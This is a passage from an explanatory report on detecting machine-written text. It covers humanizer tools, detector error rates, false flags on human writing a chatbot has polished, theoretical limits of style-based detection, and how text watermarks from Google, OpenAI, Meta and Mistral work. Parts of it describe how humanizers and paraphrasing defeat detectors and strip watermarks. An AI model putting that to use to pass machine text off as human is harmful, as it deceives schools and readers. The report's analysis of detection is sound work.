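In *Triospect*, Bao and colleagues try to avoid the problem by scoring a text's content separately from its expression, since humanizers mainly change the expression. A language model writes a plain summary of the text, which keeps the ideas but loses most of the style. It also writes a version that keeps the style but replaces the ideas, so that "Jane was walking through the park" becomes "[Person] was walking through [location]". An existing detector scores the original and both new versions, and a classifier combines the three scores. On humanized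 text, including the output of commercial tools, this improved the AUROC by 22.3% over a strong detector that scored only the original. The separation is imperfect because a language model's summary has its own style.

### Edited human text and humanized machine text

Karr and colleagues' other main result, which applies to writers like the student with the field report, is that detectors often flagged human abstracts after AI rewrote them. When Gemini rewrote abstracts without seeing the articles, Pangram flagged 64% of the rewrites of abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%, respectively. Neither detector had flagged any of the original 2013 to 2015 abstracts, so the rewriting must have caused the flags in that group.

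Suppose a university lets students polish their own work with a chatbot but forbids machine-written work. If 100 students polish their abstracts and 100 others submit humanized machine text, Pangram would flag about 80 of the first group and 3 of the second, based on its rates for recent abstracts. About 96% of the flagged students would have followed the rules. Pangram would still catch nearly all students who submitted a chatbot's abstract without humanizing it.

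The comparison has limits. Karr and colleagues point out that flagging a polished abstract is an error only if the rules permit polishing. The edits were also not especially light, because the researchers told Gemini to improve the prose, make it sound more human, and change at least something. A request to correct only grammar might produce fewer flags. Both companies now advertise labels that distinguish lightly edited from fully generated text, but the study used a single score and did not test those labels.

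Even so, the pattern penalizes people who use a chatbot openly. Second-language writers have the most reason to ask for such help, although the study did not include them as a separate group. The field may also matter. Among the original abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 27% in theology, 24% in political science, 10% in computer science and 2% in chemistry. It flagged none of the older originals in any field, so it doesn't simply mistake theological prose for a machine's. Theologians may have used chatbots more, or their own style may have become more like that of chatbots.

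Humanizing also made detection less likely for abstracts that nobody had rewritten for the study. Pangram flagged 15% of the recent originals in their published form, but only 3% after they had gone through Undetectable AI. Honest writers who fear a false accusation therefore have some of the same reasons to use a humanizer as dishonest writers.

### When rewriting makes text easier to detect

An ordinary model's edits can leave traces even when the aim is to hide such traces. Baidya and colleagues took 200 machine-written answers from each of two collections and had a small open model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, rewrite them twice. The first round made light changes to style, and the second made heavier changes to the result. They scored all versions with five detectors that they had trained on early ChatGPT text. The table gives the AUROC for some of the tests.

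| Detector | Collection | Original | Light rewriting | Heavy rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Simple explanations | 0.953 | 0.995 | 0.899 |
| RoBERTa | Mixed subjects | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.962 |
| DistilBERT | Mixed subjects | 0.990 | 0.951 | 0.857 |
| DeBERTa | Mixed subjects | 0.885 | 0.923 | 0.900 |

Light rewriting made the text easier to detect in nine of the ten combinations of detector and collection. The exception in Baidya and colleagues' results was DistilBERT on mixed subjects, although they write that there were no exceptions. They suggest that the small rewriting model added its own patterns to ChatGPT's, which gave the detectors more to detect. Heavy rewriting lowered the AUROC below its original value in eight of the ten combinations.

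Even DistilBERT, the detector most affected, still caught 67.5% of the heavily rewritten answers on mixed subjects at its usual threshold, compared with 99.5% of the originals. The rewriting came from a small general-purpose model that was only asked to sound human. Commercial humanizers have weakened better detectors much more, probably because their makers design them to evade detection.

The effect also depends on the detector. Wang and colleagues compared human-written passages from US government agencies with versions that a model had rewritten in a stereotypical chatbot style, and with humanized copies of those versions. Humanizing raised the AUROC of Binoculars from 0.54 to 0.65 and that of Fast-DetectGPT from 0.57 to 0.69. It lowered the AUROC of Jev, a general-purpose model for choosing between options, from 0.94 to 0.86. Jev was the best of the five detectors tested, but at a threshold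 of 0.5 it misclassified 24% of the human originals as machine-written.

### What happens to the facts

A rewrite that escapes detection can still be useless to the writer if it changes what the text says. Jabarian and Imas published StealthGPT's rewrite of a machine-written news story about a state senate that had voted down a training requirement for lawmakers. The rewrite attributes the lack of a requirement to "a recent court loss", although the original story involved no court.

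Wang and colleagues measured such changes across all 363 outputs in the October 2026 leaderboard, for which 11 tools each rewrote 33 source texts. Their program listed the numbers, dates, names of people and organisations, and quoted passages in each source, then checked whether the output kept each one. Twenty of the 33 sources contained at least one such item. Each tool changed or dropped at least one item in 35% to 65% of those 20 texts.

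The tools changed quotations most often. Every tool reworded or dropped at least 11 of the 15 quoted passages. That is less serious than it sounds, because only six of the passages were statements by named people, and the rest were text such as sample phrases and placeholders. The tools altered numbers or names in 11% to 58% of the texts that contained any, and ten of the 11 tools did so in at least a fifth. In a field report, one such change could introduce a wrong temperature or date.

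The checking program made mistakes. In an audit of 20 pairs of texts, 26 of the 31 changes it reported were real, and the disputed ones included "two decades" becoming "twenty years". It also missed some real changes. One tool turned advice to rest two or three days before an event into advice to take it easy the day before, and the program didn't report the change because the number 2 appeared elsewhere in the text. Another AI system did the audit, so a human check would be stronger evidence.

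Wang and colleagues also tested whether tools that evade detectors better are less accurate. They ranked the 11 tools on both measures and found a correlation of −0.46, where −1 would mean that better evaders always kept fewer facts and 0 would mean no relationship. The 95% confidence interval (−0.65 to 0.08) includes 0, so the data do not establish a trade-off. Poor evasion did not guarantee accuracy, since the two tools that detectors caught most often still altered something in 55% and 45% of the texts.

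Some of the damage may be avoidable. An open humanizer whose makers instruct it to preserve every fact lost at most 2.8% of the numbers and 1.1% of the names in the government passages. It still reworded at least two thirds of the quotations, and most of those were statements by named people.

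## Whether detection by style has a theoretical limit

Humanizers and detectors keep overtaking each other, but some researchers argue that detectors must eventually lose for good. The best-known version of this argument comes from *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023). It has four steps:

1. People and models both write some texts more often than others. A distribution, which gives the probability of every possible text, describes the habits of each.
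2. The difference between the two distributions limits how well any detector can do if it sees only the text.
3. Better models imitate human writing more closely, so the difference shrinks.
4. Even the best possible detector therefore comes ever closer to guessing.

### How the limit works

The total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions is the largest gap that any test of the text alone can achieve between the share of machine texts it flags and the share of human texts it flags. Suppose a weather report consisted of a single word. People write "grey" 50% of the time, "cloudy" 30% and "overcast" 20%, while a model writes "grey" 30%, "cloudy" 20% and "overcast" 50%. The best test flags only "overcast", which catches 50% of the model's reports and wrongly flags 20% of people's, so TV is 0.3. TV ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no text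 in common.

A detector's catch rate can therefore be at most its false positive rate plus TV. Averaging this maximum over all false positive rates, and capping it at 100%, gives a limit on the AUROC:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.5, the limit is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. With a TV of 0.1, it is 0.595, little better than guessing. A school that accepts few false accusations faces a stricter limit. At a false positive rate of 1%, a detector can catch at most 51% of machine texts if TV is 0.5, and at most 11% if TV is 0.1. Catching 90% would require a TV of at least 0.89.

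### How more text restores detection

The limit applies to one text at a time. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a detector can often examine many texts from the same source, such as all the posts from a Twitter account. If human and machine writing still differ at all, enough texts will reveal the difference.

Suppose people use a closing "-ing" clause in 50% of their posts and a model does so in 60%, and their posts are otherwise alike. The total variation distance (TV) between them is then 0.1. A detector that flags every post with such a clause catches 60% of the model's posts and wrongly flags 50% of people's. Over 500 posts, a person will use the clause in 250 on average, and the model in 300. A cutoff of 275 misclassifies only about 1% of accounts of either kind. If the model's rate were 55%, the same accuracy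 would require 2,000 posts, because halving the difference quadruples the number needed.

Chakraborty and colleagues derived a general formula for n, the number of texts that the best detector needs to reach a target AUROC of A:

n ≥ ln(2/(1 − A)) / TV²

| TV for one text | Highest possible AUROC with one text | Texts needed for an AUROC of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 22 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 133 |
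| 0.1 | 0.595 | 530 |
| 0.05 | 0.549 | about 2,100 |
| 0.01 | 0.510 | about 53,000 |

These numbers are rough because the formula assumes that the best detector reaches the AUROC limit, which is not true of every pair of distributions. Without that assumption, the same reasoning gives about 920 texts instead of 530 for a TV of 0.1.

In one experiment, giving a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. In theory, a second independent text would have raised it only to about 0.81 if the scores were normally distributed, so something else about the set-up probably helped.

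The formula also assumes that the texts are independent, so that each one provides new evidence. Sadasivan and colleagues object that sentences in one document are related, and that a teacher can't ask a student for many essays on one assignment. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their own result to related sentences and found that detection requires more of them but remains possible.

A detector can need more text when neighbouring tokens are correlated. In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) simulated a detector that averages a score over all the tokens in a passage, with a moderate correlation between neighbouring tokens. It needed 298 tokens to catch 80% of machine texts at a false positive rate of 1%. By their formula, 161 would have been enough if the tokens had been independent.

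### How large the difference is now

The limit and the reply are both mathematically sound, and which matters more depends on how large TV is. Nobody can measure TV directly for real texts, because there are far too many possible texts. But TV is at least a working detector's catch rate minus its false positive rate.

Desai and colleagues, one of whom works for Pangram Labs, tested detectors on 24 public collections of essays, news, fiction and other writing, with texts averaging 751 words. Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. TV for these texts must therefore be at least about 0.97, which puts the limit on the AUROC above 0.999. Even for Amazon reviews averaging 80 words, Pangram's error rates in Jabarian and Imas's test imply a TV of about 0.99,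 although Jabarian and Imas had tuned the threshold to those reviews.

So the theoretical limit hardly restricts detectors on undisguised chatbot text. It might restrict them more on humanized text. Pangram missed at least 97% of the humanized abstracts in Karr and colleagues' study, but that doesn't show that TV is small, because a better detector might detect a difference that Pangram did not.

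### Whose writing counts as human

Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that human writing has no single distribution, since a novelist, a schoolchild in an exam and a scientist writing in a second language all write differently. The argument so far depends on there being one. Model output also varies with the version, the prompt and later editing. A detector for general use has to work for every combination of human writer and model output.

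This matters for false accusations because a model's writing can be far from the human average but close to one person's. Garland (2026) worked out the consequences in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*. Suppose 10% of students write so much like a model that TV is at most 0.05 for each of them. A detector that catches 80% of machine texts must then flag at least 75% of these students' own work, or 7.5% of all honest work. A university that tested one honest essay from each of its 10,000 students would make about 750 false accusations. If it capped the false positive rate at 1% for every student, the detector could catch at most 6% of machine texts.

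The 10% and the 0.05 are illustrations, not measurements. Garland defends them partly with Liang and colleagues' 2023 study, in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of essays by non-native speakers. But that result shows only that those detectors were poor, since Pangram later flagged none of the same essays. In a follow-up, Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, and the average false positive rate fell to 11.6%. Machine editing made the essays look more human to the detectors, which also points to a flaw in them.

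Desai and colleagues' results are also hard to reconcile with Garland's figures. If 10% of their human writers had been that close to the models, their detector, with its 97% catch rate, would have flagged at least 9% of the human texts, but it flagged only one in 9,687. However, their collections may have contained few of the students Garland has in mind. The task also matters, because a 500-word summary of an assigned article leaves students and models less room to differ than an essay on personal experience.

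Evidence also suggests that individual writers differ enough to be identified. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, one at a time. Without a list of candidates or access to the web, it named the right reviewer for 55% of 15,000 reviews that had never been public. A review's subject may have helped as much as its style, and the method depends on how much of a person's writing the model saw in training. Given 91 stories by unknown writers, Claude Opus 5.5 identified none of the writers. For most students, comparing a text with their own style would require samples of their earlier work.

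### Whether models converge on human style

Sadasivan and colleagues ran two tests of their assumption that better models are closer to human writing. In the first, they trained small neural networks on artificial three-token sequences, and the larger networks matched the data more closely. In the second, they compared four sizes of GPT-2 with web text of the kind it was trained on. The true total variation distance was too hard to estimate, so they replaced every token with one of five group labels. The larger versions of GPT-2 were again closer to the human text, but the labels discard most of what makes a style recognisable.

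All these models were trained only to predict the next token, which rewards imitating human text. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025), a later restatement of the argument, calls convergence with human text "the intended goal of LLM training". But developers also train chatbots to give the answers people prefer, which may not be the ones a person would have written.

Reinhart and colleagues found that this later training moves models away from human style, and several newer comparisons support this. For *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026), Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues had models write opening paragraphs for New York Times articles and measured the variety of their grammar. Human journalists used the most varied sentence structures, and their writing barely changed between 2023 and 2025. The newer models, all trained to follow instructions, used less varied grammar than older models without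 that training, even though most of the newer models were larger. The newer models also avoided names, dates and measurements. The older and newer models received different kinds of prompts, which may explain part of the gap between them.

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) found that each of 13 models differed from human writing on at least 15 of 24 features, and that instruction-trained and leading models did no better. All 13 overused "However" at the start of a sentence, for example. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* likewise found that newer or larger models were not necessarily closer to human style, and that base models were often closer than instruction-trained ones.

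These studies describe what models do by default. Sadasivan and colleagues' limit holds for any two distributions of text, including one person's writing and the output of a model trained to imitate that person. *When Detection Fails* (2025) reports that detectors are much less reliable on social media posts from models fine-tuned on such posts.

A few examples in the prompt can also help, depending on the model. In *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), a detector mistook 1.9% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's imitations of people's emails for human writing when the model saw no samples, and 54% when it saw five. For GPT-4o's imitations of Reddit posts, five samples raised the figure only from 0.3% to 0.7%. A determined user can therefore bring about convergence, but better models don't automatically produce it.

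### One comment or 500 posts

The limit is most likely to matter for short texts. Janga and Zhan tested the detector Binoculars on encyclopedia, news and review passages, setting the threshold for each length so that it would flag about 5% of human texts. It caught 11% of machine-written passages of 10 tokens, 29% of those of 100 tokens and 59% of those of 200 tokens (100 words is about 130 tokens). *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) found a similar decline for several detectors when student essays were cut from about 300 words to 50. However, the commercial detectors' results on Amazon reviews show that better software can identify short machine-written texts much more reliably.

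A detector that uses one threshold for all lengths also flags more short human texts by chance, because its average score varies more over fewer tokens. When Janga and Zhan applied the Binoculars threshold for 200 tokens to shorter human passages, Binoculars flagged 19% of those with 100 tokens and 29% of those with 10. They recommend that a detector give no verdict when a text is too short.

An account's history can make even a weak detector useful. At its rates for 100-token passages, Binoculars would flag about 25 of 500 posts by a person and about 147 of 500 posts by a model, so the total can help tell them apart even though a single flag means little. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) looks for automated accounts this way. It runs two detectors on every tweet by a user and computes the average score, the spread and the share of high scores. A 2024 survey, *Detecting AI-Generated Text*, notes that joining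 an author's separate posts into one text also helps.

But if a detector relies on a wrong idea of what human writing looks like, more posts only make a false verdict look more certain. Janga and Zhan also tested a simpler detector that measures how predictable a text is. On 50-token passages, it flagged about 5% of human texts overall but 13.2% of those from Wikipedia, and it caught only 9.7% of machine texts. Someone who wrote 500 posts in the style of Wikipedia would therefore collect about 66 flags, more than the 49 expected from a model.

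Accounts that mix human and machine posts are also harder to judge. If a person writes four fifths of the posts and a model writes the rest, the difference from a fully human account is a fifth of what it would be if the model wrote them all, and a detector needs 25 times as many posts. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) proves a similar result for single documents, showing that a detector needs more sentences when a machine-written text contains more human-like passages. A student's report polished by a chatbot is difficult for the same reason if it keeps most of the student's sentences.

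### Why a watermark escapes the limit

A watermark avoids the limit by giving the detector a secret key to check the text against. Suppose a text contains 200 places where several words would do, and the key marks half of the candidates at each place as favoured. A person who doesn't know the key will choose a favoured word about 100 times, give or take 7. A model that uses the key to choose favoured words 70% of the time will do so about 140 times. A detector with the key can easily tell the two apart, but nobody else knows which words were favoured, and to them the model's choices can look just as they would without a watermark.

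The total variation distance between human and machine text can stay small even when the distance between the two, each paired with the key, is close to 1. Schnell describes adding the key as changing the experiment rather than beating the limit.

A dispute about random numbers shows why a watermark's key has to be secret. Kirchenbauer and colleagues, who designed an early text watermark, argued that the limit was irrelevant even for models without a watermark. Software picks tokens using numbers that seem random but are determined by a starting value called a seed. For a given prompt and seed, a model can produce only one text, which a person would almost never write by chance, so TV is already close to 1. Sadasivan and colleagues replied that no practical detector can use this difference without knowing the seed. A watermark detector can use such a difference because the provider keeps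 the key.

The key also makes it matter much less whose writing counts as human. Neither a novelist nor a second-language student knows the key, so both should match the favoured words only by chance. The provider can therefore calculate the false positive rate in advance instead of estimating it from samples of human writing. But if another model paraphrases the text, it replaces many of the word choices that carried the pattern, and the difference the key revealed between machine and human text shrinks again.

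## How a statistical watermark is written and read

A watermarking program turns a secret key and the last few tokens into numbers that look random, then uses those numbers when it chooses the next token. To check a text, a detector recomputes the numbers from the key and the text and measures whether the tokens fit them better than chance would explain. The detector does not have to run the language model, so checking takes little compute. The main schemes differ in how the numbers influence the choice of token and in how the detector scores the text.

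### Green lists

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed the best-known early scheme. For each new token, the program takes four steps:

1. It feeds the key and the preceding token, or the last few tokens, into a hash function. The function always turns the same input into the same number, but nobody can predict that number without the key.
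2. It uses the number to shuffle the vocabulary and puts a fixed share γ of the tokens on a green list. The other tokens are red.
3. It multiplies the probability of every green token by a fixed factor and rescales the results so that they add up to one.
4. It draws the next token from these new probabilities.

Suppose the text so far is "The weather today was cold and", and the model gives "grey" 50%, "overcast" 40% and "damp" 10%. If only "overcast" is green and the factor is 7.4, its probability rises to 83%, while "grey" falls to 14% and "damp" to 3%. The program makes a new list for the next position, where "overcast" may be red.

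The detector recreates each list and counts G, the number of green tokens among all T tokens. A text without the watermark should contain about γT of them. The z-score gives the distance from that expected count in standard deviations:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

If half the vocabulary is green, an unwatermarked 200-token text should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.1. If the detector finds 130, z is 30/7.1, or about 4.2. Text without the watermark would score that high about once in 90,000. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* uses a cutoff of z above 4, which has a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. A 16-token text can reach a z of 4, but only if every token is green.

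This calculation treats each token as a separate piece of evidence. If a sentence happens to contain many green tokens and the text repeats it 20 times, the calculation counts those tokens 20 times. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), a newer scheme from Meta, avoids this by scoring each combination of a token and its preceding tokens only once.

Green lists also change how the model writes. Suppose the model gives one word a 90% probability and another 10%, and each has an even chance of being green. With a factor of 7.4, the less likely word appears about 17% of the time, averaged over all lists. A smaller factor would distort the text less but also weaken the watermark.

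### Leaving the model's probabilities unchanged

A distortion-free watermark avoids that drawback because, averaged over all possible keys, every token keeps the probability that the model gave it. Xiang Li, first author on the paper about OpenAI's watermark textGrain, explained the idea in an interview with Fan (樊, 2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. Suppose a model is equally likely to call the weather warm or cold. Half of the keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. The average is still 50%, but a detector with the right key can compute which word that key favoured.

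Scott Aaronson and Hendrik Kirchner devised the first such scheme for language models, which takes its name from the Gumbel distribution in statistics. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, describe how it works. The program uses the key and the last few tokens to give every candidate token v a number R between 0 and 1. If p is the probability that the model gives the candidate, the program chooses the one with the highest value of

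R^(1/p)

| Candidate | Probability p | Number R | R^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "grey" | 50% | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| "overcast" | 40% | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| "damp" | 10% | 0.90 | 0.35 |

"Damp" has the highest number but loses because the model considers it unlikely. It would have needed a number above 0.945 to beat "overcast".

The rule preserves the model's probabilities. Choosing the highest R^(1/p) is the same as choosing the lowest value of −ln R / p. If R is random, that value behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at rate p. Among several such events, each comes first with a probability proportional to its rate, so the rule chooses "grey" 50% of the time, "overcast" 40% and "damp" 10%.

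The detector recomputes R for each token in the text and adds up the results:

S = −Σ ln(1 − R)

"Overcast", with an R of 0.80, contributes 1.61 to the score. In text without a watermark, tokens contribute 1 on average, so a 200-token text scores about 200, with a standard deviation of 14. The score's exact distribution can be derived mathematically, and at this length a threshold of 234 gives a false positive rate of 1%.

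### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google's scheme, SynthID-Text, chooses each token in a knockout tournament. The program draws the entrants at random from the model's probabilities, so a likely token may enter several times. It uses the key and the previous four tokens to give every entrant a score of 0 or 1 for each round. The token with the higher score wins each match, and the program breaks ties at random.

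Suppose a tournament has three rounds and therefore eight entrants: four copies of "grey", three of "overcast" and one of "damp". "Grey" scores 0, 1 and 0 in the three rounds, "overcast" scores 1, 0 and 1, and "damp" scores 1, 0 and 0.

| Round | Matches | Winners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | grey–overcast, grey–grey, damp–overcast, overcast–grey | overcast, grey, damp (after a tie), overcast |
| 2 | overcast–grey, damp–overcast | grey, overcast (after a tie) |
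| 3 | grey–overcast | overcast |

The program writes "overcast". To check a text, the detector looks up every token's scores for all the rounds and averages them. Text without the watermark should average 0.5. In this example, "overcast" averages 0.67. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds instead of three. More rounds give more evidence per token, but every round reduces the choice left among tokens, so each later round adds less.

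Matches between two entrants leave the model's probabilities unchanged, because "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely to win their match when averaged over all keys. Larger matches can change the probabilities. If two copies of "grey" meet one "overcast", "grey" would win a fair draw 67% of the time but wins the tournament match only 58% of the time. Dathathri and colleagues offer larger matches for users who will accept some loss of quality in exchange for a stronger watermark.

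In a test of the distortion-free version on Google's chatbot Gemini, the system sent a random share of real queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark. Across about 20 million responses, the share of thumbs-up ratings among all ratings was 0.01% higher with the watermark, and the share of thumbs-down ratings was 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller test, people compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side and showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

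This is strong evidence that the watermark does not make individual answers noticeably worse. It reveals little about variety, because a person rating one answer cannot see how similar it is to the answers other people received. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that their configuration makes answers to the same prompt somewhat more alike.

### A strong signal or varied answers

The Gumbel scheme has a more serious version of this problem. With a fixed key, the same prompt always produces the same text, so a user who asks the chatbot to try again gets an identical answer. The model can also get stuck in a loop within one answer, because when it repeats a few words, the program computes the same numbers as before and may choose the same next word again. Dathathri and colleagues prevent such loops by switching off the watermark wherever the preceding four tokens have already appeared in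 the answer.

Entropy shows why a stronger watermark signal means less variety. In Li's example, the choice between "warm" and "cold" has an entropy of 1 bit. After a key shifts the odds to 70 to 30, 0.88 bits remain, so the watermark has removed 0.12 bits. If the key settled the choice, it would remove the whole bit. Each word would then provide about eight times as much evidence, but everyone who sent that prompt would get the same word. Sander and colleagues prove in the TextSeal2 paper that a distortion-free watermark cannot gain more evidence from a token than the entropy it removes.

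TextGrain, which OpenAI introduced in October 2026, limits this loss with an explicit entropy budget, β. If β is 10%, the key may remove at most a tenth of the entropy of each choice. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) describes the mechanism. The program uses the key to divide the vocabulary into blocks and to fill a table with random scores, with a row for each block and several columns. In each column, it then shifts probability towards the blocks that score well, as far as the budget allows, while keeping each block's average probability across the columns the same. This is an optimal transport problem, a type of problem first studied to find the lowest-cost way to move goods.

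For the weather sentence, suppose there are two columns and two blocks, one with "grey" and the other with "overcast" and "damp". The key selects a column, and the program draws the word from that column's probabilities.

| Word | Column 1 | Column 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "grey" | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| "overcast" | 24% | 56% | 40% |
| "damp" | 6% | 14% | 10% |

The averages match the model's own probabilities. Within the second block, "overcast" is always four times as likely as "damp", as in the original. The key removes 0.12 of the 1.36 bits, about 9%, so this table would fit within a 10% budget. The final draw is still random, so the same prompt can produce different answers under the same key.

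Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee found that textGrain's design makes its watermark harder to detect in text with few open choices. Their theorem concerns very long texts and ignores constant factors, so it does not give detection rates for ordinary essays. In an unedited text of n tokens, textGrain's signal disappears when the chance of anything but the most likely token falls below about 1/√n, while the Gumbel signal lasts until about 1/n. For 10,000 tokens, those limits are roughly 1% and 0.01%. The small number of columns causes the weakness, not the budget itself, since the two researchers built another scheme that removes the same amount of entropy and remains detectable where textGrain does not. Both work at the University of Pennsylvania, as Li does.

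Meta's first scheme, TextSeal, kept answers varied by using two keys and choosing between them at random for each token. The detector had no record of which key produced a token, so it had to average the scores from both. This halved the signal but reduced the random variation only by a factor of √2, so the detector needed about twice as much text to compensate.

TextSeal2 combines the keys instead, then mixes in fresh randomness that the detector cannot reproduce. It converts each candidate's number R into a value on a bell curve and computes

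mixed value = ρ × key's value + √(1 − ρ²) × fresh value

The program converts the result back into a number between 0 and 1 and applies the Gumbel rule. Suppose the keys give "overcast" a value of 1.5, the fresh value is −0.5 and ρ is 0.8. The mixed value is 0.9, and the number for "overcast" falls from 0.93 to 0.82. The mixed values follow the same bell curve as the values before mixing, so every token keeps its original probability. The scheme is the plain Gumbel method when ρ is 1 and adds no watermark when ρ is 0. The mixing formula comes from AutoMark, another scheme from 2026.

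TextSeal2 also aims to keep the watermark intact under speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation. A small model drafts several tokens at once, and the large model checks them and replaces the first one it rejects. In Meta's experiments, these replacements made up about a third of the text. Earlier schemes either left them unmarked or marked them with another key, while TextSeal2 marks them with the same keys as the rest of the text.

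Mistral, a French AI company, published its own scheme on 2 December 2026. In *Keyrings and TextOrca* (2026), the program holds several sets of keys, called keyrings, and secretly picks one for each request. With enough keyrings, two people who send the same prompt will usually get different answers. Mistral tested between one and 64. More keyrings can make detection harder, because a detector that tries all 64 has 64 chances of a false match and so needs stronger evidence from each. The scheme can also mix in fresh randomness with AutoMark's formula.

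TextOrca, the detector for Keyrings, weights tokens according to how probable they were. It also works on other schemes, and it found more of the answers marked with TextSeal's watermark than TextSeal's official detector did. Part of Mistral's advantage therefore comes from better detection rather than a stronger watermark.

The table shows what each company reports for its own scheme.

| Scheme | What keeps answers varied | Length of text | False positive target | Share detected |
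|---|---|---|---|---|
| textGrain (OpenAI) | A limit on the key's influence | 200 tokens | 1% | About 80% |
| TextSeal2 (Meta) | Fresh randomness for each token | 200 tokens | 0.1% | 91% |
| Keyrings (Mistral) | A hidden keyring for each request | 256 tokens | 0.1% | 91% to 95% |

These rates do not show which scheme is best, because the companies used different models and kinds of text. Each direct comparison comes from the maker of one of the schemes, and the maker's own scheme always does at least as well as the others. Google found that SynthID-Text was easier to detect than the Gumbel method. Meta found that TextSeal, which builds on the Gumbel method, was easier to detect than SynthID-Text. OpenAI said that textGrain matched or exceeded the other approaches it tested, including SynthID-Text, but Rijo notes that the company gave no figures.

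In Meta's later test, with similar variety for all schemes, TextSeal2 detected 91% of answers, and textGrain and SynthID-Text each detected 89%, a difference within the margin of error. Under speculative decoding, TextSeal2 detected 89%, textGrain 67% and SynthID-Text 50%. With its own method for speculative decoding, textGrain reached 84%, but the large model accepted fewer drafts. Mistral reports that Keyrings did better than all three. Mistral also used a computer to check the proofs of its scheme's guarantees, but those proofs do not cover this comparison.

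Detection rates for textGrain depend heavily on the test. Meta's researchers detected 89% of 200-token answers watermarked with textGrain at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while OpenAI reported only about 80% at the more lenient rate of 1%. Meta used a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, at a temperature of 1. OpenAI's models are probably more certain about the next word, which leaves less room for a watermark, and the two companies may also have used different budgets.

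### Why some text carries almost no signal

A watermark can influence a word choice only where the model has real alternatives. *Invisible Entropy* (2025) gives the example of Python code, where "np" almost always follows "import numpy as" and the entropy of the choice is only 0.048. *Entropy-Guided Watermarking for LLMs* (2025) mentions a request for Shakespeare's most famous saying, to which the best answer is "To be, or not to be". A person and a model would both write the same words, so no detector could tell them apart, whatever key it used.

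A green list could force a mark into such text, but only by replacing a correct token with a wrong one. A distortion-free scheme leaves the text correct and gets almost no signal from it. Sander and colleagues show in the TextSeal paper that the average Gumbel score of a marked text is at least

T + 0.645 × H

where H is the text's total entropy, measured with natural logarithms instead of base 2. The table gives the exact average for three imaginary texts of 200 tokens. An open choice is one like "grey", "overcast" or "damp", and a nearly fixed one is like "Berlin" as the capital of Germany, with a probability of 99.9%. The threshold is 234, for a false positive rate of 1%.

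| Choices in the text | Average score | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| 200 open | 343 | Nearly all |
| 50 open, 150 nearly fixed | 237 | A little over half |
| 200 nearly fixed | 201 | About 1% |

When the writer has little freedom in choosing words, the detector flags watermarked text hardly more often than text without a watermark. This affects mathematics, much computer code, quotations, and lists of names and dates. According to Rijo, OpenAI detected about 95% of 400-token passages on psychology, but its detection rate was "substantially lower" for content such as mathematics. A computer program may still carry some signal in its comments and variable names, where the writer has more freedom.

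A better scheme can't remove this limit entirely. *TTMARK* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper bound on the average z-score for distortion-free schemes that choose one token at a time and add up standardized scores. For choices like "Berlin", the bound is 0.063 per token. Because z grows with the square root of the text's length, a text made up of such choices would need at least 4,000 tokens to reach an average z of 4.

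Chen and colleagues' scheme, TTMark, makes a watermark easier to detect at the same entropy by choosing tokens in pairs. When entropy is low, the signal from one choice is roughly proportional to its entropy, so a pair, which has about twice the entropy of a single token, gives about twice the signal. The text contains half as many pairs as tokens, so the total signal stays the same, but the random variation falls by a factor of √2 and z rises by about 41%. In a test on 200-token texts with a false positive rate of 0.001%, adding pairs to SynthID-Text raised the detection rate from 50.3% to 73.2%. Choosing in pairs takes more computation, because the model has to compute what would follow each possible first token before it chooses one.

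A detector can also give more weight to tokens where the model had a real choice. Sander and colleagues do this for TextSeal with a second, smaller language model that estimates the entropy at each point in the text. The token with the highest estimated entropy counts ten times as much as the one with the lowest. *Invisible Entropy* instead trains a small program to predict only whether the entropy is above a threshold. Both methods help the detector ignore uninformative tokens, but neither can add evidence that was missing from the model's original choices.

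A lightly polished draft carries little signal for the same reason, since each word the model copies is nearly fixed. Human-written passages around a marked one also dilute the signal. Suppose a student places a chatbot's 200-token paragraph, with 130 green tokens, in an essay with 1,800 tokens of human writing, about 900 of which happen to be green. The whole essay then has about 1,030 green tokens out of 2,000 and a z-score of 1.3, far below any reasonable cutoff, although the paragraph alone scores 4.2. TextSeal's detector therefore also searches for marked sections within a document. In Meta's tests, it still detected them confidently when the document was ten times as long as the marked text. A detector that examines many sections is more likely to find a high score by accident, so it needs a higher threshold.

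### Traces in other models

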